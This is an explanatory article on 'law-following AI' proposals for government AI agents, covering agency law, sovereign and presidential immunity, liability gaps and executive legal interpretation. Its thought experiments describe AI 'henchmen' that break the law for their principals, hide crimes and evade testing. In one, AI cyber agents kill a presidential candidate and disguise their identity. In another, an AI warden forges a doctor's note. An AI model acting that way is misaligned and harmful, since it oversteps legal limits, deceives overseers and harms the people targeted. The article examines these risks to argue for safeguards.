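# Law-following AI in government service and the duty to refuse unlawful orders

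## What is law-following AI, and what changes when a government gives the orders?

Law-following AI is artificial intelligence that serves whoever commands it, but only within the law. It refuses illegal orders, and it refuses to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The term also refers to a policy of legally requiring such behaviour, and to a young field of research on how to bring it about (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, first sketched the idea in online posts in 2022. The fullest statement is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025), which argues that the case for it is strongest where the AI works for a government.

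### Principals, agents and henchmen

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics, which both study what happens when one party acts for another. A principal is the person or body, such as the head of a tax office, that an agent acts for and takes instructions from. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running software or sending orders, with little step-by-step direction. In the tax office, this could be a system that reads returns, picks the ones to audit and sends out the letters. The Fordham article uses a more demanding definition, a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, but acknowledges that a statute would need a looser one. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that computer scientists and lawyers share a worry about agents of every kind, because instructions never spell out everything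 and the agent has to fill the gaps as the principal would wish, without going further.

An intent-aligned AI does what its principal means it to do. If ordered to clear an audit backlog by June, it works through the files instead of deleting them. No developer can yet guarantee intent alignment, so a principal who wants the law obeyed may still end up with an agent that breaks it.

Better engineering would fix that fault, but it would not help when the intention itself is unlawful. If the head of the tax office wants the governing party's opponents audited, a perfectly intent-aligned agent audits them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, give nearly the same example and add that the agent could pick its targets without leaving a record that the victims could use in court. A principal may also want a result and not care how the agent gets it. A law-following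 agent in the tax office would refuse to single out the opponents but carry on with the other audits.

The opposite of a law-following AI is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, all things considered. They compare a cautious henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could lead to the loss of the whole shipment. The henchman breaks the law when the gain to its principal exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that detection would bring. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described this outlook in 1897 as that of the "bad man", who cares about the law only so far as it lets him predict what will happen to him. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast him with someone who takes what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view" and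 accepts a rule as a guide to conduct. They leave open the disputed question of whether an AI can hold an attitude at all. On their account, it is enough that engineers can build an agent that behaves as such a person would.

AI henchmen would have some advantages over human accomplices. They would not trade testimony for a lighter sentence, their operators could erase their memories, and they might hide a crime even from the principal, who could then deny knowledge of it. The authors expect a market for them, since any legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who wants something the law forbids.

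An AI henchman seems to have even less reason to obey the law when its principal is a government. Its only reason is the harm that a breach would do to its principal. If no court will punish the government, little harm remains except political embarrassment, which secrecy can prevent. A human official in the same post also has personal reasons to obey, such as fear of prison, reputation and conscience.

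### The proposal

The Fordham article argues that the law should keep AI agents out of high-stakes government roles unless their makers have designed them to obey a core of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel most strongly about this for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and prisons, and the longer article adds the military and the intelligence services. They do not ask agents to obey every law. They write that it matters far more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they accept that an agent might sometimes act when the legality is in doubt. They have no settled view on whether private users should face the same requirement.

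Law-following AI is meant to obey the law by design. A speeding fine punishes an offence afterwards, while a speed bump makes the offence hard to commit, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software offers unusual scope for speed bumps. The proposal is to build a similar constraint into the AI agent. Because current language models can read statutes and judgments as written, the agent would have a general disposition to find out what the law requires and comply with it. Earlier scholars tended to imagine a law-abiding machine as one that followed a list of statutes turned into code. To enforce the requirement, examiners would test each agent before deployment, and the government could use only those that reached a set score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress attach this requirement to the money agencies use to buy and run AI agents.

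Law-following AI has precedents in the rules for people and companies that act for others. Under ordinary agency law, a human agent has no duty to carry out unlawful instructions. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. But these rules all work through people, whom a court can punish or an employer can dismiss. Nobody can usefully threaten an AI agent with prison, so the proposal is to design agents to follow the law rather than rely on penalties. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can produce this disposition, and whether a test can detect its absence in an agent that behaves well only while examiners are watching.

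The proposal also depends on a new legal category. The law now imposes duties only on persons, and an AI is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which bear duties but need not have rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025), a critical evaluation, treats this category as the proposal's central innovation. At a workshop of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025, some feared that the category would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. Others thought it did not go far enough, because a tribunal could not fairly decide whether an AI had broken a duty without allowing it some procedural rights, such as counsel or an appeal. In their report on the workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues accept the point about rights. A deployment test could probably go ahead without fully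 settling these questions, because its examiners need only ask whether a human official who did the same thing would have broken the law.

AI companies already train their models on ethical principles of their own choosing, a practice called value alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues give three main reasons for AI to follow the law as well. First, the law has more legitimacy, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts review it, whereas a developer's values are those of a small group of employees. They cite the uproar in 2024 when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Second, the law has authoritative sources in constitutions, statutes and decided cases, and no list of moral principles commands comparable agreement. Third, the law has procedures for settling disputes about what it means, and ethics has none. They do not regard the law as a complete moral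 guide, since plenty of wrongful conduct is legal, and they do not want to remove other constraints. The third reason is the weakest of the three when the AI's principal is a government, because many of the rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows that the choice between the law and a supplier's own limits is already a practical question.

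### Cyber SEAL Team Six

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is in a hard fight for re-election against Senator Stephens, who leads her in several swing states. New polls show that she would do much better against his running mate, Representative Rivera. Palmer decides to make Rivera her opponent instead, by any means necessary.

The armed forces still have many human officers throughout the chain of command. But the president also has many AI military advisers, and some can send her orders directly down the chain so that she stays in control of the forces in a crisis when she cannot reach the secretary of defense. AI agents also do much of the military's work in cyberspace, finding and patching weaknesses, repelling intruders and gathering intelligence. One group, Cyber SEAL Team Six, is named after the Navy's commando unit and specialises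 in dangerous and sensitive operations.

Palmer secretly orders this team, through one of her AI advisers, to assassinate Stephens. The agents study his travel plans and find that a self-driving bus will carry him over the Mackinac Bridge on Tuesday, between campaign events in northern Michigan. They plan to hack the bus and hide their identity by routing their communications through several layers of anonymous relays and imitating the coding style of well-known foreign hacking groups. On Tuesday afternoon they take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board.

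The story adapts a hypothetical about a president who orders SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised in her dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The Supreme Court majority held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within the exclusive powers of the office. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity would cover such an order, but the argument requires only that some future president might believe it does and act on that belief. The order is unlawful either way, since the killing would be murder under US military law and an attack on a civilian under the law of war. Human commandos would have had a duty to refuse it.

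The story is limited as evidence because it is a thought experiment, and the paper does not claim that AI agents will increase lawbreaking overall. The plot depends on two design decisions. Somebody built a channel through which an AI can pass on a president's order without any officer seeing it, and somebody set no limit on the cyber team's obedience. Without that channel, the order would reach a human being, who might refuse to carry it out. Law-following AI would limit the cyber team's obedience. An adviser with the same constraint could also refuse to pass the order on, so the plan could fail at either point.

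More generally, a head of state who wants to rule unlawfully needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and clerks, each of whom can refuse. Replacing them with loyal AI agents would remove that safeguard without anyone having to repeal a law. One possible response is to ban governments from using AI agents, at least for coercive work. The authors take no firm position on when a ban would be right, but they are sceptical of a broad one because capable agents could improve public services, regulators may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted private ones, and rival states may not hold back. They acknowledge that the compulsory testing in their own proposal could also slow adoption, and they call this perhaps the most significant objection to it.

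### The state as principal

Governments are already adopting AI. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini models, and on 1 September 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reported its expansion to products from OpenAI and xAI. Later that month Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that figure to a senior defence official, while Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, put the number of heavy users far lower. Most of these people may only be asking questions. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, reports that defence staff built over 40,000 custom agents in the first week of a Google tool and have deployed more than half a million since. The figure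 does not separate assistants that draft memos from systems that act unattended. Civilian agencies are moving in the same direction. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, told an October conference that his agency no longer had the staff to keep a person in the loop. He wants AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop and compared the alternative to giving a gun to a child. Farm administration is very different from military hacking, but Rojas's reason was budgetary and could apply in any agency that loses staff.

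Four features make a state an unusual principal for such agents. First, every penalty after the fact is weaker because nobody can sue a state without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity, and because many officials have protections of their own. Second, the executive interprets the law for itself. In the United States the president, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, can issue readings of the law that bind the whole executive branch, so an unlawful order may arrive with an official opinion that it is lawful. Third, a government can rely on unpublished legal opinions, court rulings or directives, which the public, and perhaps the agent, cannot check. Fourth, national-security exceptions remove defence and intelligence work from many rules, or loosen the rules for it, in the agencies where an obedient agent could do the most harm.

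## Why is it not enough to sue or prosecute the government afterwards?

Under American law, the victim of an unlawful government act can sue the government, the official responsible or a contractor that did the work, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. Immunities and exceptions have long obstructed all of these routes. AI agents make the problem worse because most of the routes that are still open depend on finding a human to sue or charge.

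### Immunity does not make an act legal

An official who is immune may still have broken the law. *What Is Trump Immunity?* (Vázquez 2025) distinguishes three things that lawyers call immunity. The first is exemption from a legal duty, as when soldiers who kill enemy fighters in battle are exempt from the law of murder. The second is exemption from the penalties for breaking a duty that still applies. In the third, the duty and the penalties both apply, but a particular court lacks the power to hear the case. Only the first makes the act legal. In the other two, the act is still illegal, and another penalty or another court may be available.

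Sovereign immunity can protect the government from a lawsuit, but it does not make the government's act legal. The US Supreme Court explained this in February 2026, in a case about a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees alleged that the company running it, GEO Group, had made them clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The company claimed to share the government's immunity. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, distinguished a defence, where the defendant argues that it obeyed the law, from an immunity, where it does not need to argue this. Her main example, quoted in Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, was that sovereign immunity protects the government "regardless whether the Government violated the law". Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought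 the distinction too simple, because the immunity of individual officials often depends on whether they broke the law.

International law treats state immunity similarly. Between 1943 and 1945, German forces massacred Italian civilians and deported other Italians to forced labour. Italian courts later let victims and their relatives sue Germany, which did not dispute that the acts were unlawful. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by hearing the claims. The majority reasoned that state immunity is a procedural rule with no bearing on whether the conduct was lawful, so even grave war crimes did not remove it. Vázquez notes that this immunity applies in other countries' national courts but not before international tribunals. This is little help to individual victims, because only states can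 bring cases to the International Court of Justice.

An AI henchman would treat an unlawful act as permitted if its principal had immunity for it, because it weighs only the consequences for that principal. A law-following agent would refuse, since the usual immunities do not change what the law forbids.

### Suing the government

Until 1946, almost everyone the federal government had wronged needed Congress to pass a private bill, a statute for one person's benefit, according to the reference entry *Federal Tort Claims Act*. That Act lets people sue the United States for many of the wrongs its employees commit, but Congress kept several exceptions. The discretionary-function exception bars claims about an official's exercise of judgement, and the combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from the armed forces' wartime combat activities.

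The second exception would cover many military uses of AI agents, and the first might cover much of the rest. The Supreme Court has already treated the choice of a weapon's design as a matter of discretion. In *Boyle* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Court's majority in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) recalled that the government could not be sued for selecting that design. Choosing an AI agent, or deciding how tightly to restrict it, looks like a similar decision. The Act is also limited to the wrongs of employees, and an AI agent is not an employee, so a claimant would probably have to show that a person supervised it carelessly.

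The states have their own immunity. Some have waived much of it, but courts in Alabama have described that state's version as "almost invincible".

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is a stronger remedy than damages because it can prevent the harm, and it is available when damages are not. In 1952 President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued the secretary, and the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against him. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe injunctions as the preferred remedy for violations of the Constitution. But the victim has to know about the plan and reach a judge in time, and the order has to work on whoever will carry out the plan. O'Keefe and colleagues observe in the Fordham article that a court can order a principal to keep its AI agent from doing something, but a henchman would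 then look for a way to get the same result without exposing its principal to punishment for contempt of court.

### Suing the official

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. Federal officials are harder to sue. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed damages claims against federal officers for violating the Constitution, but it has since sharply narrowed that right. For ordinary claims such as negligence, the Westfall Act of 1988 replaces the employee with the United States as defendant if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The victim must then sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, subject to its exceptions. The Westfall Act does not apply to constitutional claims, but the narrowing of *Bivens* has largely shut those out. Someone injured by a federal officer can therefore have no one to sue.

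Officials of both kinds also have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. When an official loses, the employer usually pays. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz, who found that this practice, called indemnification, is almost universal for police officers. This weakens the deterrent, since the officer seldom pays, but it also lets the victim collect the money. A victim who cannot sue the state may therefore in effect be paid by it, but only if there is an official to sue.

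### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of what can happen without that official. A prisoner in a state with strong sovereign immunity needs a dose of medicine every day for a month, or his eyesight will be permanently damaged. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer to ask for an emergency court order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and by then the damage is permanent.

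If the warden is human, the prisoner cannot sue the state but can sue the warden under Section 1983. Qualified immunity would probably not protect the warden, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that deliberately interfering with a prisoner's prescribed treatment violates the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The state has probably agreed to indemnify its wardens, so the prisoner is likely to receive compensation.

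Now suppose the warden is an AI agent that runs the prison by sending orders to the staff through a digital interface, and it forges the same note for the same reason. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", and the AI is not one. The state's promise to indemnify the warden does not help the prisoner, because the warden has no liability for the state to cover. The pharmacist believed the note, and staff who fail to give treatment by accident do not ordinarily violate the Constitution. The state is still immune. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no avenue of redress, and that this is because an AI agent replaced the human official.

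The conclusion is a little too strong. The example does not mention the official who put the AI in charge, and the prisoner could sue that person under Section 1983. But officials are liable under that statute only for their own conduct, so he would have to prove that this official knew of a serious danger to prisoners and ignored it. He might succeed if the official had seen reports of the AI forging notes before, but he would probably fail if the official had bought a well-reviewed system and had no warning. He would probably win against a human warden and probably lose when the warden is an AI, which is still a serious loss of protection. Even if he won, the money would not restore his sight.

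### Suing the supplier

The example also leaves out the company that supplied the AI warden. Contractors are easier to sue than governments, as two Supreme Court decisions confirmed in 2026. In the Colorado case, the justices held that a federal contractor does not share the government's immunity and has only a defence, which dates from a 1940 case. The defence protects a contractor that followed the government's instructions, but only if the government could legally authorise the work.

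*Hencely* extended the point to war zones. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for the military contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, and sued Fluor for failing to supervise Nayeb. Lower courts rejected the claim because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The majority repeated an example from *Boyle*: if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature.

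If the government orders an AI agent for its abilities and the contract doesn't address whether it may forge documents, the agent resembles the air conditioner in *Boyle*, which was ordered only for its cooling capacity. The supplier might well be liable if the agent forges them. But *Boyle* also protects the maker of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of the dangers it knew about. An armed force that wanted an agent without legal limits could write that into the specification, and the supplier would then have a good argument that nobody can sue it.

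Some scholars want to make it easier to sue AI companies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend negligence to economic and emotional injuries that a model causes by acting much as a serious human wrongdoer would. These changes would help the prisoner, but they would put pressure on the company, and the official who wanted an obedient agent would pay nothing.

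### Prosecution, and the people who fear it

Federal criminal law punishes officials who wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, with penalties up to death in the worst cases. But a prosecutor has to choose to bring the case, and federal prosecutors work for the executive. A president can also pardon those involved.

*Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from charges that Donald Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election, made former presidents harder to prosecute. The Supreme Court gave them absolute immunity for acts within the president's exclusive powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the case would pose "no dangers" of intruding on the executive branch. Just Security's *The Supreme Court’s “Presumptive Immunity” Standard* describes this test as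 part of an especially baffling doctrine.

Lawyers disagree about how much presidential immunity matters. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) treats the ruling's consequences for presidential power and the rule of law as far more important than its effect on Trump's own case. A Lawfare analysis argues that Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion would not protect a president who ordered the assassination of a rival. *How Important Is Presidential Immunity* (2025) points out that prosecution was never much of a threat to former presidents, because many leave office in old age and some of their offences would stay hidden. On this view, the criminal liability of the president's subordinates was always the more important check.

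Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, makes the same argument from experience. Goldsmith (2024) explains in *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States* that almost every presidential crime needs the help of people who can go to prison for it. In 2004 the Justice Department concluded that about half of Stellar Wind, a secret programme of warrantless surveillance, violated criminal statutes. The president declared the whole programme lawful. Very senior officials prepared to resign, and the White House backed down. Goldsmith says they had many reasons, but many of them told him at the time that fear of criminal investigation was a main one. He also cites Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report, which documented ten occasions when Trump sought to obstruct the investigation into Russian interference in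 the 2016 election. Many of Trump's closest aides refused to carry out his instructions, and a note from the White House counsel's office recorded "serious concerns about obstruction".

These examples do not separate fear of prosecution from conscience, professional pride or concern for reputation. They also involve senior people with ready access to lawyers, and a junior clerk might have complied. The examples do show that subordinates can stop a president, and that some of them were thinking about the risk of prison.

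Whether subordinates will remain liable is now disputed. Vázquez shows that it depends on what kind of immunity the president has. If the president is exempt only from punishment, the order is still illegal and an aide who carries it out commits a crime. If the president is exempt from the legal duty itself, the order is lawful and so is obeying it. He finds the Court's opinion unclear, though one passage suggests exemption from the duty, because the majority held that the president keeps exclusive authority over Justice Department investigations even when they are alleged to be shams. Morrison (2025), in *All The Presidents Men*, argues that the ruling seems to make officials who conduct sham investigations at the president's request as immune as the president. *Writing a Rule for the Aegis* warns that the Court's reason for granting immunity, to keep the threat of prosecution from making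 presidents timid, could also apply to the aides on whom they depend. Jeffrey Clark, a former Justice Department official who helped Trump challenge the 2020 result, has already claimed the president's immunity in proceedings to disbar him. Goldsmith expects that claim to fail, because the ruling rests on the president's unique position and because the Court refused in 1982 to give presidential aides absolute immunity from civil suits.

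If Morrison is right, law-following AI would lose some of its value too, because an agent told to open a sham investigation might conclude that the president could lawfully order it. To refuse, the agent would have to rely on the Constitution itself, and Vázquez points to an older Supreme Court decision implying that prosecutions brought in bad faith are unlawful.

AI agents would weaken the check that Goldsmith describes even if the courts reject Clark's claim. No one can imprison an AI agent, and it has no career to lose. In the story of Cyber SEAL Team Six, nobody who knows about the killing could go to prison for it except President Palmer. Goldsmith called the immunity ruling relatively insignificant because presidents need human accomplices. If presidents no longer need accomplices, the main deterrent left is their own liability, and the ruling put the extent of that liability in doubt.

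Some people could still be prosecuted. For example, an engineer who installs or maintains these systems could be guilty of a crime if they removed an agent's legal limits to help commit it. But engineers usually know much less than soldiers or pharmacists about what a particular order will do, and ignorance is often a defence.

### Could legislators close the gap?

Congress could create a new right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen sue the government, without the immunities that block similar suits over human officials. The Federal Tort Claims Act shows that Congress can allow suits against the government, but also that it may limit them. The Act keeps exceptions for discretionary decisions and combat, where a lawless agent could do some of the worst damage.

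The law could also hold employers liable for their AI agents' wrongs, as it does for those of human employees. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable this way only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an agent with no legal duties can't commit one. That is one reason the institute wants AI agents to have legal duties. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses schemes that pay victims of AI agents quickly without deciding who was at fault. Such a scheme would compensate the prisoner, but officials would have little reason to choose a better warden if nobody was found at fault.

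Another option is to make the official who deploys an agent liable for what it does. Like the old warden, that official would have something to lose. This would work best against a careless or malicious official, and less well where the agent behaves far worse than anyone asked. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI saw this as one of the cases where liability seemed inadequate, because it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible for an agent that used criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction. If a president deployed the agent personally, the immunity question would also arise again.

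The workshop participants disagreed about whether rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability would give private companies adequate incentives. Those who doubted it argued that companies insure themselves, so liability changes their behaviour only if insurers can price the risk or help to reduce it. They added that insurers seem to have done little to improve security practices in the comparable field of cybersecurity. The participants agreed more about governments, and few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. They were scholars who had come to discuss law-following AI, so this is weak evidence of what lawyers in general think, but many of them criticised other parts of the proposal.

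O'Keefe and colleagues give two more reasons why new rights to sue would not be enough. A victim has to discover what the agent did, which becomes harder as agents become better at deception, and then prove that it caused the harm. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also find it troubling in principle for officials to treat breaking the law as an option as long as they accept the penalty, because the public expects them to refuse illegal orders.

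Governments already rely heavily on preventive measures. Officials swear oaths, several people must approve important decisions, and a felony conviction generally bars someone from the FBI and the armed forces. Testing AI agents before deployment would add to these precautions, and could also make personal liability fairer and easier to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest holding liable anyone who knowingly uses an agent that is not law-following. A court applying this rule to an official could ask whether the agent had passed its test, without having to trace a particular injury back through the agent's decisions.

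But a testing requirement needs enforcement too. The agency that wants an obedient AI agent may be the one that skips the test, and if nobody can challenge the omission, the rule will fail for the same reasons as the lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could cancel regulatory directives that come from AI henchmen, as they already set aside other unlawful agency actions. The court would not need to award damages or find a human culprit. This would work well for a tax demand or a new regulation, which the people affected know about and can challenge in court. It would do very little about a covert operation that is over before anyone outside the government knows of it.

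## Who decides what is lawful when the executive interprets the law for itself?

An AI agent that refuses illegal orders needs a way to tell which orders are illegal. A court can ultimately decide this for an agent working for a private company, but when the agent works for the US government, a government lawyer usually decides. Those lawyers answer to the president, who may have given the order.

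### How the executive reads the law

The federal executive branch has about four million workers and more than 20,000 lawyers, according to the February 2025 essay *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". To do that, a president must decide what the laws mean, and on the traditional view that decision binds the rest of the branch. Presidents leave nearly all of this work to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The OLC has about 39 attorney posts in the Justice Department's budget figures for 2027. It answers legal questions from the White House and the agencies, settles legal disputes between them and, according to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, reviews all executive orders for form and legality. Each agency also has a general counsel,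 whose staff handle everyday questions and follow the Justice Department's interpretation of the law. Each armed service also has uniformed lawyers under a judge advocate general.

Officials, courts and members of Congress all treat opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as binding on the executive branch, though not on the president. In *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, Clarke and Epps (2025) found that this rests on custom, and that the custom is more recent than most lawyers assume. The 1789 statute that created the post of attorney general required only "advice and opinion". Early attorneys general mostly wrote letters offering recommendations, and as late as 1882 Attorney General Benjamin Brewster told President Arthur that an attorney general's opinion was "advisory only".

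OLC's lawyers interpret the law using principles that favour presidential power, so they are not neutral in the way judges are supposed to be. Under the office's own guidance, they should still give their best understanding of the law rather than defend what the White House wants as an advocate would. They usually follow the office's earlier opinions, and they sometimes refuse to approve a White House request. *Political Threads in Legal Tapestry*, a computational study of 12,879 pages of OLC opinions, found that Republican and Democratic administrations use noticeably different language, especially about presidential power, though the gap has grown little in recent years. Word choice is only indirect evidence of how either party's lawyers decide cases.

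A president can also bypass the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). In *The Law Presidents Make*, Renan (2017) argues that legal review inside the executive has always been a tool of the president rather than an outside check, and that White House officials increasingly settle sensitive questions in informal discussions among agency lawyers. In 2011, for example, when President Obama wanted to continue bombing Libya past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, he adopted the view of the State Department's legal adviser instead of OLC's.

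On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission. Three days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything".

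The February 2025 essay accepts that the order mostly restates an old doctrine. It objects to the order combined with the dismissals, the appointment of Trump's former personal lawyers to the top legal posts and the sidelining of OLC, which together could leave nobody in a position to tell the president that a plan is illegal. The evidence about OLC dates from early in the administration and comes partly from private conversations, but Clarke and Epps also thought the White House had bypassed normal review.

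The order uses the civil service definition of an employee, which does not include AI agents. It does include the officials who configure them, and the order gives those officials a strong reason to build the president's reading of the law into the agents.

### Why courts seldom settle the question

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a legal opinion can govern for years before anyone with the right to sue challenges it. Clarke and Epps mention OLC opinions on religious freedom, from 2019 and 2021, that still bind the executive and have had little attention from courts. Courts have even less chance to review OLC's reading of criminal law, because a judge will examine conduct that OLC approved only if a later administration charges the people who relied on the approval.

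The opinion may also come after the act. American forces began striking suspected drug-smuggling boats on 2 September 2025, and OLC completed its memorandum on the legal authority for the strikes three days later. In *Opinion & Order*, federal judge Engelmayer (2026) noted that the government had still not published the memorandum.

When courts do hear these questions, OLC often loses. Zachary Price, a law professor who used to work in the office, lists several defeats in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation* (2020), including rulings on an immigration programme and on the president's power to fill vacancies while the Senate is away. So the executive's interpretation is a poor guide to how a court would rule, but for many orders it is the only one anyone will give.

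### The torture memos

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA asked how harshly it could treat prisoners it suspected of terrorism. A federal statute made torture a crime and defined it as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in custody. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed two opinions. The one addressed to the White House counsel set out a general theory, in which only "extreme acts" counted as torture. It added that prosecuting interrogators for what they did in the war against al-Qaeda might be unconstitutional, because it would interfere with the president's power to conduct the war. The other, addressed to the CIA, approved particular techniques for use on one prisoner. In March 2003 Bybee's deputy, John Yoo, sent the Pentagon a similar opinion. CIA staff relied on this advice when they used waterboarding,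 which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning.

The lawyers had therefore argued both that the statute did not cover the techniques and that it could not restrain the president if it did. OLC later withdrew the opinions as unsound. Goldsmith, who headed the office, withdrew the general one in 2004, after the press had obtained it. A Justice Department ethics review concluded in 2010 that Yoo had shown "poor judgment". David Margolis, the senior official who decided the matter, called it a "close question" whether Yoo had knowingly or recklessly misled his client. He did not find misconduct, mainly because Yoo sincerely held his views.

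In practice, reliance on the opinions protected the interrogators. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance, and a special prosecutor looked only at those who had gone further. Congress had already given interrogators a statutory defence in 2005 and 2006. It covered people who did not know that an officially approved practice was unlawful, if a person of ordinary sense would not have known either, and it made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor. But no court has ruled on whether an OLC opinion is a defence in itself.

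Price thinks that relying on official legal advice should protect officials from punishment, within limits. Punishing them for following advice they could not check is unfair, and it would discourage them from asking for advice at all. Secrecy rules may also prevent them from consulting an outside lawyer. But if a legal opinion always protected the people who relied on it, a president could in effect cancel a criminal statute by finding a lawyer willing to write the opinion. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1804, when it held a naval officer liable for damages even though he had followed the president's mistaken instructions.

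Price proposes protecting officials from government penalties if they relied on a signed opinion from OLC or the attorney general and its conclusions were reasonable, even if a court would have disagreed. Less formal directives would protect them only if the directives followed from an earlier reasonable opinion or were in fact correct. In private lawsuits, reliance would give no special protection. He would not extend blanket immunity to people who relied on the torture memos, because their theory of presidential power went beyond even OLC's own generous precedents. He admits that the interrogators probably could not have known this, and accepts some unfairness to them in order to discourage sham opinions.

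The argument from fairness does not apply to an AI agent, which has no career or liberty to lose and can read the statute and the cases that the opinion left out. There is therefore less reason to excuse an AI agent than a CIA officer for relying on official advice. The remaining reasons for deference concern the government as a whole, which needs its staff and machines to act on a consistent view of the law.

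### Four rules an agent could follow

Suppose the CIA had used an AI agent in August 2002 to plan interrogations and send instructions to its staff. An officer tells the agent to schedule waterboarding and attaches the OLC opinions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how a law-following agent should decide whether an act like this is illegal, but leave the question open.

The simplest rule is to accept the executive's reading. The government already expects this of human staff, and an elected president answers for the result. The rule would also stop a good deal of wrongdoing, since a prison warden who forges a doctor's note has no OLC opinion to support him. But the CIA officer does have one, so the agent would schedule the waterboarding and continue until OLC changed its opinion. Requiring a signed opinion with written reasons would not help, because the torture memos met that standard. Under the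 2025 executive order, the president's own opinion is controlling even if he gives no reasons, so an agent following this rule would obey any order that he first declared lawful.

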